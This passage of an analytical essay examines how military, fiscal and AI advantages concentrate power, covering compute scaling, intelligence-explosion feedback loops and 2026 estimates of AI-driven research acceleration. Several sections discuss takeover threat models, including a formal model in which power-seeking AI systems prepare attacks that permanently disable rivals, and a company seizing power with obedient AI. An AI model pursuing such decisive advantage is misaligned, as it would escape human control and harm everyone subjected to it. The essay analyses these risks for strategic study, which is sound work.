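All five had gunpowder throughout, but they differed much more in taxation. Relative to wages, English taxes per person rose tenfold between 1500 and 1780, while Ottoman taxes fell slightly. Poland's revenue went from half of England's in 1500 to a twentieth in 1780. Its assembly of nobles could act only unanimously, which blocked reform, and by 1795 its neighbours had divided up the whole country.

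Gennaioli and Voth explain the divergence with a model of two rulers who can each pay to centralise their tax system. When money hardly affects who wins, both hold back, because a richer treasury is mainly a bigger prize for the enemy. As money matters more, the ruler of a united country invests heavily, while the ruler of a divided one, for whom reform is costlier, falls behind or gives up. Both invest as much as they can only when money matters a great deal.

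The model also shows which ruler would gain from a war. Suppose the two rulers have revenues of 60 and 40, and a war destroys a tenth of the total and leaves the winner with the remaining 90. The poorer ruler gains on average by attacking if its chance of winning is above 44 percent, and the richer one if its chance is above 67 percent. If each spends all its revenue on fighting, Tullock's contest formula gives the richer ruler a 55 percent chance when decisiveness m is 0.5, so the poorer one attacks. At m = 1 the richer ruler's chance is 60 percent and neither attacks. At m = 2 it is 69 percent and the richer ruler attacks. Wars therefore tend to break up large holdings when resources have little effect on who wins, and to enlarge them when the effect is large.

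### What it takes to adopt a weapon

A state or group that owns a new weapon may still be unable to use it well. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that whether a state or group adopts a major military innovation depends on how much money it requires and how much the organisation has to change. He called this adoption-capacity theory. Aircraft carriers require a great deal of money and organisational change, and very few navies have ever operated large ones well. Nuclear weapons are expensive, but a state can add them without rebuilding its whole army. Suicide bombing is cheap but requires a group to recruit and fight differently, and Horowitz found that long-established groups were often slow to adopt it.

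Costly innovations tend to favour states that are already rich, while innovations that mainly require new ways of working can favour newcomers, because older organisations have more habits to give up.

Trying out an open AI model costs little, but using a million AI agents to run a country's logistics would take a huge amount of hardware. The government would also have to decide which officers the agents replace, who checks their work and who takes the blame for mistakes. A young company built around AI agents might get several times as much work from each chip as an old ministry does. That could make up for having a fifth as many chips, but probably not a thousandth as many.

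### When dispersed arms beat large states

Orwell's own examples are among the best evidence that scale doesn't always win. He mentions Boers, Bulgars, Abyssinians, Moroccans and Tibetans, who obtained rifles and fought for their independence, sometimes successfully. The Boers of the Transvaal defeated a British force in 1881 and regained self-government, and the Ethiopians destroyed an Italian army at Adwa in 1896.

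Ethiopia was itself a large state, whose emperor had bought modern rifles in bulk and brought around 100,000 men against an Italian force of some 17,000. When Italy returned in 1935 with aircraft and poison gas, it conquered the country within eight months. When the Boers fought Britain again from 1899 to 1902, Britain and its empire sent about 450,000 troops, burned farms, put civilians in camps and won. Even the American rebels had French money, soldiers and warships.

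Weaker sides have won more often in recent wars. In a 2001 article, the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft examined wars since 1800 in which one side was at least five times as strong as the other. The weaker side won 12 percent of these wars in the first half of the nineteenth century and 55 percent between 1950 and 1998. The Vietnamese communists outlasted the United States, though they had heavy weapons from the Soviet Union and China. The Taliban, who had far less outside help, returned to power in Kabul in 2021.

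In these wars the weaker side usually won by making the occupier lose more from staying than it gained. The occupying state withdrew with its government and economy intact, and the victors had no means of pursuing it. Widespread weapons can thus protect many small actors from rule by a large one without making them its equals. They give less protection to people inside the small states, since many of the movements that won such wars then built centralised and often harsh governments.

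### One open model, two data centres

Hardware limits how many copies of an open model an actor can run, how fast they work, and how long each can reason before answering. Suppose a small actor has 100 chips and a large one has 100,000. Both download the same open model, which needs ten chips per copy. The small actor can run ten copies and the large one 10,000.

If output is proportional to computing power, the large actor gets a thousand times as much done. Work that would take the small actor a year takes the large actor less than nine hours. If each AI copy can examine one program a day for security flaws, the small actor can examine ten programs a day and the large actor 10,000.

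Returns may diminish strongly instead. Take a case in which output doubles only when hardware grows 32 times, so that output is the fifth root of computing power. The large actor then gets just four times as much done. The next table puts these advantages into Tullock's formula, treating output as fighting effort:

| How output grows with hardware | Large actor's advantage in output | Its success at m = 1 | Its success at m = 2 |
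|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 1,000 times | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| As the square root | 32 times | 97% | 99.9% |
| As the fifth root | 4 times | 80% | 94% |

Strongly diminishing returns give the small actor a real chance, but the large one is still the clear favourite.

Which row applies depends on the work. Some projects consist largely of steps that have to follow one another. Even if such steps take up only ten of the 100 days that one copy would need, the large actor's thousandfold advantage in hardware makes it less than twice as fast. Its 10,000 copies finish in just over ten days, and the small actor's ten copies finish in 19.

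The result changes if there are a thousand such projects. The large actor assigns ten copies to each and finishes them all in 19 days, while the small actor needs about 27 years. Diminishing returns apply to adding hardware to a single task, so they protect the small actor only if the large one has few useful tasks. A government trying to watch a whole population, or to break into many networks at once, has many such tasks.

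The benefit of scale also depends on difficulty, and is largest on the problems that are hardest for the model. If each attempt at a problem has a one in three chance of success, ten attempts almost always solve it and 10,000 add little. If the chance is one in 10,000, the chance of at least one success is 0.1 percent with ten attempts and 63 percent with 10,000. These figures hold only if the attempts are independent. Copies of one model tend to repeat each other's mistakes, so the true gain from more copies is smaller.

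Large operators also pay less for each answer. A chip reads the model's weights from memory once for a whole batch of requests, so a busy host uses the chip much more efficiently than someone with a single question. A small actor can share this saving by renting from the host, but then it depends on the host.

An army gets harder to command as it grows, but this might be less of a problem for AI copies. They start with the same knowledge, don't compete for promotion and can exchange reports at any hour. They may still duplicate work or spread errors to one another. But if they can coordinate with little effort, one of the main limits on the size of human organisations would constrain them less.

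### Who has the computing power

Segal's figures for American and Chinese computing power describe countries. Among companies, computing power is less concentrated than the attention paid to the leading laboratories might suggest. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025. That share excludes Google, which trains its leading models on its own chips, and it measures use rather than ownership.

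Epoch AI reports that the record computing capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since xAI's Colossus 1 opened in August 2024. At that rate, the largest site in December 2026 would have about 16 times the capacity of Colossus 1. A holder would have to triple its hardware every year to keep the same fraction of the largest site's capacity.

Few organisations can pay for this. Anthropic told investors that it had committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Fortune). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate.

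Anthropic does not have to pay most of the total soon. *Anthropic's $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that $69.8 billion is due in the year after September 2026 and that payments run until 2045. *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that conditions or termination rights apply to $213.8 billion. Still, the payments for that one year slightly exceed a year of revenue at the latest rate, and a smaller company would struggle to find anyone willing to sign such contracts.

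Anthropic's accounts also contain direct evidence of an economy of scale, in which companies that can commit to buying computing power for years pay less for it. Nolan reports that the computing power Anthropic bought on short contracts cost significantly more than what it had secured in multi-year deals, and that this was the main reason for its operating loss. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply capacity. If that continues, buyers without long contracts will probably face higher prices or have to wait.

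Large commitments are also risky for the company that makes them. If cheaper methods or weaker demand left Anthropic with more computing power than it could use, it would still owe much of the money it had committed. Early modern states had the same problem with fortresses and war debts, and heavy borrowing helped bankrupt the Spanish crown several times.

### Better methods and smaller training runs

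Hardware would matter less if progress came mainly from better methods. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and outside estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, added that some used considerably less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

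A run of 10²⁶ operations would take roughly 2.9 million days on a single chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and spends 40 percent of its capacity on useful work. A cluster of 30,000 such chips would finish in a little over three months. Many governments and large companies could manage that, provided they know the methods. The small actor with 100 chips would need about 79 years.

The statement covers most of the Claude models, so the strongest may have used more computing power. A reader pointed this out in reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. In the post, backslashN worried about international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. If capable models need less computing power than the designers of those agreements assumed, clusters too small to monitor could soon produce dangerous models. McCandlish drew a similar lesson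 for national law. Anthropic had supported 10²⁶ operations as a starting point for regulation in California, and since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold ten times lower.

Estimates of how fast training methods improve differ widely. Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the computing power needed in the first stage of training to reach a given level of ability fell about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the yearly gain at about sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts it at 16 to 60 times, but it also counts the later stages of training and includes only the models that reached each level with the least computing power. An actor with a thousandth of the leader's hardware could train a model as good as the leader's current one after about six years at the first rate, four at the second, and 1.7 to 2.5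 at MIRI's.

By then the leader will have advanced further. If it knows the same methods, it can apply them on a thousand times the hardware, and it can still run a thousand times as many copies of any model both can train. Better methods make any fixed level of ability cheaper to reach, which matters most for dangers that arise once AI passes a certain level, such as designing a pathogen. They do much less to make rivals equally strong.

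Better methods may also depend on computing power, because researchers find them by running experiments, and most experiments need chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats spending on computing power as a source of better algorithms, so in its model slower growth in computing power also slows algorithmic progress. The model assumes that software alone can't produce runaway improvement, so it can't show that this won't happen. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Whoever can afford the most experiments could therefore have a large advantage even if finished models need only small training runs, although a method that leaks or is published soon helps everyone.

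### Rulers who need fewer soldiers

Even the largest early modern armies needed people willing to serve in them. The sociologist Stanislav Andreski built a theory of inequality on this dependence in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). His "military participation ratio" is the share of the population that a state uses for war. In his theory, rulers who need a large share to fight have to treat ordinary people better, and inequality tends to grow when a few well-equipped fighters are enough, as with medieval knights.

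The share of a population that serves in the military has varied greatly. France had 268,000 soldiers and sailors in 1780, about 1 percent of its population, and mobilised roughly 8 million of its 40 million people in the First World War. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men, and to many women, in 1918. But the Soviet Union fought the Second World War with one of the largest armies in history and gave its soldiers no say in government. People gain bargaining power when a ruler needs their service, though a ruler who can punish refusal harshly enough may not have to bargain.

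Soldiers can also refuse orders to use force against the public. In February 1917 the Petrograd garrison joined the crowds it was supposed to disperse, and the tsar fell within days. In August 1991 elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Gorbachev collapsed. Refusal doesn't always work, though. In Beijing in 1989 the commander of the 38th Army refused to lead his troops against the protesters, but the government found others to do it.

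Automated forces would make it much easier for a ruler to find enough people who would obey any order. For example, if 2 percent of a country's 10 million people would do so, the ruler would have 200,000 potential recruits. Controlling the country with 100,000 soldiers would mean recruiting half of them. If each person could direct 100 machines, 100,000 machines would require only 1,000 people, or one in 200 of the potential recruits.

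Rulers have also depended on their subjects for money. In Gennaioli and Voth's model, a ruler who shares tax revenue with local power holders meets less resistance and can collect more. They cite Mark Dincecco's finding that European governments with limits on their power taxed more between 1650 and 1913 than absolutist or fragmented ones. If AI came to do most of the productive work, a government could fund itself from a few large data centres, as some governments do from oil. It would have less reason to bargain with its citizens over either taxes or service.

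Automation would also remove some of the protection that dispersed arms have given weak peoples. The United States left Vietnam and Afghanistan partly because its citizens were tired of casualties and costs. An occupier that lost only machines could stay longer, if the machines were cheap enough to replace. The defenders could use cheap machines too, and Ukraine's use of drones suggests that these can greatly help an army fighting on its own territory. But the defenders would depend on factories and foreign suppliers, which the occupier could try to destroy or cut off.

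The change might spread power more evenly among countries while concentrating it within each one. A small, rich country with few young people could field as many machines as a populous one with the same industrial output.

An automated army still needs engineers, chip suppliers, power station operators and people who can update its software. Any of these could refuse to cooperate, and some would be harder to replace than infantry. A ruler who had little to fear from a mutiny of 100,000 soldiers might have to worry about a dozen people with access to the control system, any of whom could disable the army or turn it against the government.

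## How a small lead in AI could grow

An actor that is ahead in AI may be able to use its lead to get further ahead. There are three feedback loops through which this could happen:

- AI improves AI. Models do part of the research that produces better models, which can then do more of the research.
- AI earns money. Customers pay the company with the best model, which spends the money on chips and researchers for the next one.
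- AI adds labour to the economy. A country can spend its output on machines that do people's work, and those machines produce more output.

The second loop is already operating. A company known to be ahead attracts investors and talented staff, and its extra users give it more data. But this does little to widen the gaps between the largest rivals, because Google can pay for AI out of its advertising revenue and a government can fund a developer that is behind.

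### The intelligence explosion

In an intelligence explosion, AI does most of the research that improves AI, so progress keeps accelerating. The work a given model can do could grow much faster than any human workforce. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, worldwide research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total mental work AI can do has been growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. AI's contribution can therefore quickly go from trivial to dominant. If AI did 1 percent as much research as people and its output grew tenfold each year, it would match them after two years and do ten times as much after three.

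*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits the loop in which AI improves AI into three steps, each of which can be weak or strong. Better models supply more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. More labour doesn't guarantee faster progress, because discoveries may get harder and experiments need chips.

Suppose each generation of models doubles the available research labour, and the first generation takes 12 months. The time that later generations take depends on how much harder each one is to develop and on how much the extra labour helps:

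| Work needed for each new generation | Effect of doubling labour | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 4 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the last | Effort doubles | 12 months | 9 | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| 1.5 times the last | Effort rises 1.4 times, because chips are scarce | 12 months | 12.9 | 14.8 | 16.9 |
| 3 times the last | Effort doubles | 12 months | 18 | 41 | 91 |

Only the first row is an explosion. In the other two rows, AI does a growing amount of research and progress still slows down.

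Suppose two companies both follow the first row, three months apart. At first the follower is a quarter of a generation behind. By the sixth generation, each new one takes less than three months, so the leader stays at least one full generation ahead, even though the follower has not slowed down or made any mistake.

### Outgrowing everyone else

In an earlier essay for Forethought, Davidson applies similar reasoning to whole economies. In recent history, output has grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. Two countries that grow exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative size, so an American economy eight times as large as the British one would stay eight times as large.

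AI that could replace both mental and physical labour might change this, because a country could turn its output into more workers. Davidson represents the result with a formula in which growth itself speeds up:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time, and k sets the speed. At any moment the growth rate is k times current output, so a larger economy grows faster. With k at 0.01 and starting outputs of 1 and 0.8:

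| Time | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 90 | 10 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 99 | 100 | 3.8 | 26 |

The formula gives infinite output at t = 100, which is impossible, so it can describe only a limited period. Davidson notes that output would eventually have to double every couple of years for one country to produce nearly everything. He thinks doubling times of weeks may be physically possible, but acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

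The first objection is that the formula leaves out trade. It treats each country as if it grew entirely from its own resources, but countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output. If it tried to grow without trading with other countries, they could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

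Davidson thinks the United States could pass half of world output if it led in AI. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar change would raise the American share to about 70 percent. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the share would rise from 25 percent to 73 percent. China might pass half instead, especially if advanced AI required a huge industrial build-up. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

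The second objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Without foreign chip-making machines, for example, the United States would have to repeat years of other people's work. Davidson replies that ending trade might cut every country's output to a third but leave each country's share of world output unchanged. If output then doubled every year, the leader would be back at its old level in about 19 months. A leader that could survive the loss of trade would be in a strong position to negotiate a deal to keep trading.

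This reply depends on everyone losing equally. Suppose the leader has 60 percent of output and the others have 40. If the leader's output falls to a third of its previous level and theirs falls to a half, each side ends up with 20 percent of the original total, and the leader no longer has a majority. A gradual separation would be safer for the leader, which could build replacements before giving up its suppliers, but it would also give the others time to prepare.

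Davidson finds the third objection, diffusion, the most convincing. A country that is behind can copy what the leader had to discover, and the leader's own companies would help it do so. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their systems' labour abroad. The systems might, for instance, show German workers how to make advanced robots in German factories. Germany would then have those robots and the next generation that they built.

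To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid many profitable sales, which would make the country poorer in the short run and might cause American companies to lose customers to Chinese ones. Davidson doubts that the United States is coordinated enough to do this now. A small group that had seized power with the help of obedient AI might be coordinated enough, and so might an alliance that wanted to exclude authoritarian countries. He doesn't expect fear of setting a precedent to reliably stop such an alliance.

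He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether anyone would make that effort or whether it would work. He also deliberately leaves out war, though other countries might well attack before they let a rival outgrow them.

### Resources in space

Davidson also describes how a leader could make its advantage permanent by collecting the solar energy that misses the Earth. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so the leader would have vastly more energy than the whole economy uses today.

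If each country took a share of these resources proportional to its output, a country with 60 percent of world output would get 60 percent of them, and expanding into space would not make it more dominant. It could get much more if it arrived first and could keep the others out. Davidson leaves open whether such a first-mover advantage exists. The other countries would have a strong reason to resist, because a country that controlled nearly all the energy could dominate them.

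A temporary lead could have lasting effects even if countries claim new resources only in proportion to their output. Suppose better technology temporarily gives one country 90 percent of world output. Eventually it runs out of things to discover, the others catch up, and its share of output falls again. But if it has already claimed 90 percent of the solar system's resources, the others will have only a tenth of those resources between them, even with equal technology.

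### Whether one company could do it

Davidson thinks a company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but he still finds it surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the available chips. It would then need more than half of the world's factories, machines and other productive capital, which he values at about $400 trillion in total.

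In a deliberately generous example, the company starts with $1 trillion of such capital and has nine months before a rival matches its AI. If the capital doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion by then. Davidson originally expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AI matched human abilities. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later said the AI available after an intelligence explosion would be a better comparison, and that this made fast enough doubling more plausible. The company would also need its government not to intervene while it became a major industrial power.

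### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

A leader might not need to outgrow everyone if its technology were far enough ahead. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a leader could get that far ahead even in a gradual takeoff spread over many projects. He started from AI researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that the AI transition would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

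Kokotajlo's argument has three steps. First, during the last few centuries, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could sometimes have conquered the world. For example, he thinks the Germany of 1939, sent back to fight the whole world of 1910, would have won about nine times in ten. Second, if progress is 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of it takes only 0.3 to 3 years. Third, technology companies often have leads of that length, so an AI project could plausibly have one too.

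Kokotajlo argued that a leading project can extend its lead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, which critics often say no single project can do. Suppose everyone can use 1,000 published ideas, the leading project has 100 secret ones, and its nearest rival has 50. The leader can use 1,100 ideas and the rival 1,050, even if the rest of the world produces far more ideas than the leader does. If having more ideas also helps a project find new ones, the leader's collection of secrets grows faster than anyone else's.

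The leader would have to keep those secrets long enough for its lead to grow. Britain tried to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country and failed, but Kokotajlo thought a single AI project could leak less than a whole economy. But the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, and it tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. Kokotajlo also thought rivals would find it harder to pool AI research than to join a trade embargo, because research depends on small groups of talented people talking face to face.

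In his main scenario, the leader starts a year ahead, and leaks reduce the lead to six months. His article equates those six months with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but if progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, they equal only 5 to 50 years. He set the threshold for a decisive advantage at 30 years, so the leader gains one in this scenario only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

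Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. A follower that is 90 ideas behind needs three years to reach the leader's present position if it gains 30 ideas a year, but less than four months if it gains 300. Faster progress therefore shortens the leader's head start unless the leader adds to its secret ideas at the same pace.

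He compares two projects that keep all their ideas secret to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one starting three seconds after the other. If both accelerate by 3 metres per second every second, they are 13.5 metres apart when the second car sets off and 76.5 metres apart seven seconds later. The second car still reaches every point three seconds after the first.

Davidson's two economies behave the same way. The smaller one reaches an output of 1 at t = 25 and then stays 25 units of time behind the larger one. The ratio of their outputs still rises from 1.25 to 26, because both economies grow faster over time.

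Most real projects rely heavily on public ideas, which speed up both the leader and its rivals. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, its lead in ideas may grow slightly, but its lead in time shrinks sharply. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead would have been in the twentieth century.

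The correction weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. A short lead could still be decisive, but a leader that contributes little of the world's progress is unlikely to keep its lead. Kokotajlo guessed that doing 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a company. One reader suggested that spying and leaks might not speed up as much as research, which would make secrets easier to keep. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would help enough.

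Christiano, whom Kokotajlo quotes in the review, thinks a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. He doubts that a smaller actor, such as a company, could do the same. Kokotajlo replies that a company wouldn't need to fight its government if it could gain control of it through lobbying and other kinds of influence. They disagree more about whether a company can take over a state from within than about how leads grow.

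### How many superintelligent actors to expect

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have a formal model of when a lead in time is long enough. Their actors are AI systems that seek power for themselves, but the model also works for people who control AI. The first system to become capable prepares an attack that would permanently disable the second, and the second prepares a defence. There is a single winner if:

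attack time < lag + defence time

The lag is how far the second system is behind the first. The condition does not depend on the length of the takeoff, because under the model's assumptions both systems take equally long to become capable.

Suppose an attack takes 100 days to prepare, a defence takes 50, and work on the defence starts after a lag of 51 days. The attack is ready on day 100, one day before the defence, so there is one winner. If both sides had fewer resources and needed 50 percent longer to prepare, but the lag stayed the same, the attack would be ready on day 150 and the defence on day 126, so both would survive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest limiting the resources of advanced AI systems as one way to keep several of them in existence.

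Nobody knows these times in advance, so the model can also use probabilities. Suppose the attack takes 30 days on average and the defence 10, and that the attack time, the defence time and the lag vary independently, each with a standard deviation of three days. The chance of a single winner is then 17 percent if the average lag is 15 days, 50 percent if it is 20 days, and 83 percent if it is 25 days. A small change in the lag can greatly affect this chance when the attack and the defence are likely to finish at about the same time, but has little effect when one is likely to finish much earlier.

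A system that could win might still choose not to attack. If it values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 0, it attacks only when its chance of success is above 60 percent. If it values a failed attack at 50, because it would face little punishment, it attacks when its chance is above 20 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think having more actors would help by filling the gaps between leader and follower and by increasing the number that could punish a failed attack.

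The model leaves out partial success, repeated attacks and bargaining. It also assumes that a completed defence always works. An actor with a nuclear arsenal may have completed its defence against conquest decades ago, in which case its lag in AI matters much less.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The main evidence on the first feedback loop comes from the leading companies, which have begun to measure it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, calls the results a "jagged frontier" because its agents do so much better at some kinds of work than at others. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how often the agents finished research tasks without human help:

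| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

AI agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of AI a day and that OpenAI still considers people central to AI development.

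These success rates don't translate directly into speed. If a researcher's whole job consisted of two-to-four-hour tasks and the agents' successes took none of the researcher's time, a 46 percent success rate would make the researcher 1.9 times as fast. In March the figure would have been 1.3. Checking the agents' work, dealing with their failures and waiting for chips to run experiments would all lower the gain. But agents may also do useful work that nobody would otherwise have done.

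Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. But in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). By this he meant AI that helps scientists to design, train and debug its successors. Both statements could be true if AI was doing work that kept progress from slowing down, or if its effect grew quickly in the autumn. The October report deserves more weight than a general remark in an interview because it rested on measurements.

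The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data on training, staff and unreleased models. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

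That estimate is quite sensitive to the choice of models and method. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and other reasonable methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Outsiders also can't check some of METR's best evidence, because Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. This secrecy is some evidence for Kokotajlo's prediction that leading companies would keep their discoveries to themselves.

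*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that someone who looked only at public models could still have argued that the underlying rate had not changed.

Another explanation for Anthropic's speed-up is that the company adopted an existing technique late. In a recent post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the writer nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason step by step. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025. Each company sped up once. If these had been two separate doublings at the frontier, the industry's best models would be improving at four times the old rate, and they are not. Epoch AI also found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of AI ability,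 apparently because reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as others. If late adoption explains Anthropic's speed-up, AI agents contributed less to it than METR thinks.

### The fall in pretraining loss

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 models whose pretraining loss OpenAI had published. On their measure, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

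This doesn't mean that AI progress as a whole became seven times as fast. Kaplan stresses that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became much more capable over those three years. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement.

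AI may not have caused the fall. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. One of OpenAI's founders had described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. Such a delayed improvement would produce a steep fall that ends once the accumulated research has been applied. If AI is the cause, the fall should continue, and other developers should see a similar one as their research agents improve.

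### Forecasts of an explosion

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, moved its forecasts much earlier because of METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They roughly define a superhuman AI researcher as one good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Kokotajlo, whose forecast had been the earliest in the group, had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

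The change was sudden. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. Their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, had predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in the scenario's quantitative forecasts, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to 75 percent. Those forecasts were still much closer than those of anyone who expected progress to stall.

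Davidson draws a more limited conclusion from the same METR report. He thinks it is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A doubling of speed without a matching increase in chips is evidence against the view that extra labour is nearly useless. But chips could still become the main constraint later, and some new methods may work only in larger training runs. He expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast even without an intelligence explosion.

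Whether AI progress speeds up once or repeatedly affects the balance of power. After a single doubling or tripling, rivals have a faster pace to match, but repeated acceleration could leave them further behind with each generation. The evidence from 2026 suggests that a single speedup is likely but doesn't settle whether acceleration would repeat.

### Does speeding up together widen the gap?

Suppose two companies each gain 10 points a year on some scale of ability, and the leader is 5 points ahead, which is a lead of six months. Both then double their speed. The effect depends on when each one does so:

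| When the speed doubles | Gap in ability afterwards | Gap in time afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| On the same date for both | 5 points | 3 months |
| When each company reaches the same level of ability | 10 points | 6 months |
| For the leader, a year before the follower | 15 points | 9 months |
| For the follower, a year before the leader | 5 points, with the follower ahead | 3 months |

The first case is likely if the cause is public, such as a published method or a research agent that anyone can rent. The second is likely if each company relies on its own models to do its research. Kokotajlo's two cars are a version of this second case. The history nostalgebraist describes looks most like the last case. In it, OpenAI sped up first and overtook its rivals, then Anthropic accelerated, caught up and moved ahead.

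A lead of constant length can become more dangerous as AI speeds up both attack and defence. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, suppose an attack takes 100 days to prepare, a defence takes 50, and the follower is 40 days behind the leader. The follower's defence is ready on day 90, before the attack, so both sides survive. If AI then halves both preparation times but the lag stays at 40 days, the attack is ready on day 50 and the defence on day 65, so the leader wins even though the follower has sped up just as much. If the lag also halves, the defence is ready on day 45 and both sides survive again.

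Human decisions may not speed up at all. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a twentieth century that runs ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. A government that needs a month to notice a rival's breakthrough, consult its allies and agree on a response may have enough time if the rival is six months from a decisive advantage. If the rival is only three weeks away, ministers could still be deciding whether to use a defence that the government's own AI has already designed.

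## How copying narrows a lead

A leader can pull far ahead only if it finds new methods faster than others copy them. Copying is usually easier than discovery, because a follower skips the leader's failed experiments and knows from the start that the idea works. Economists use the term "diffusion" for the spread of a technology from its developers to others.

### How followers copy

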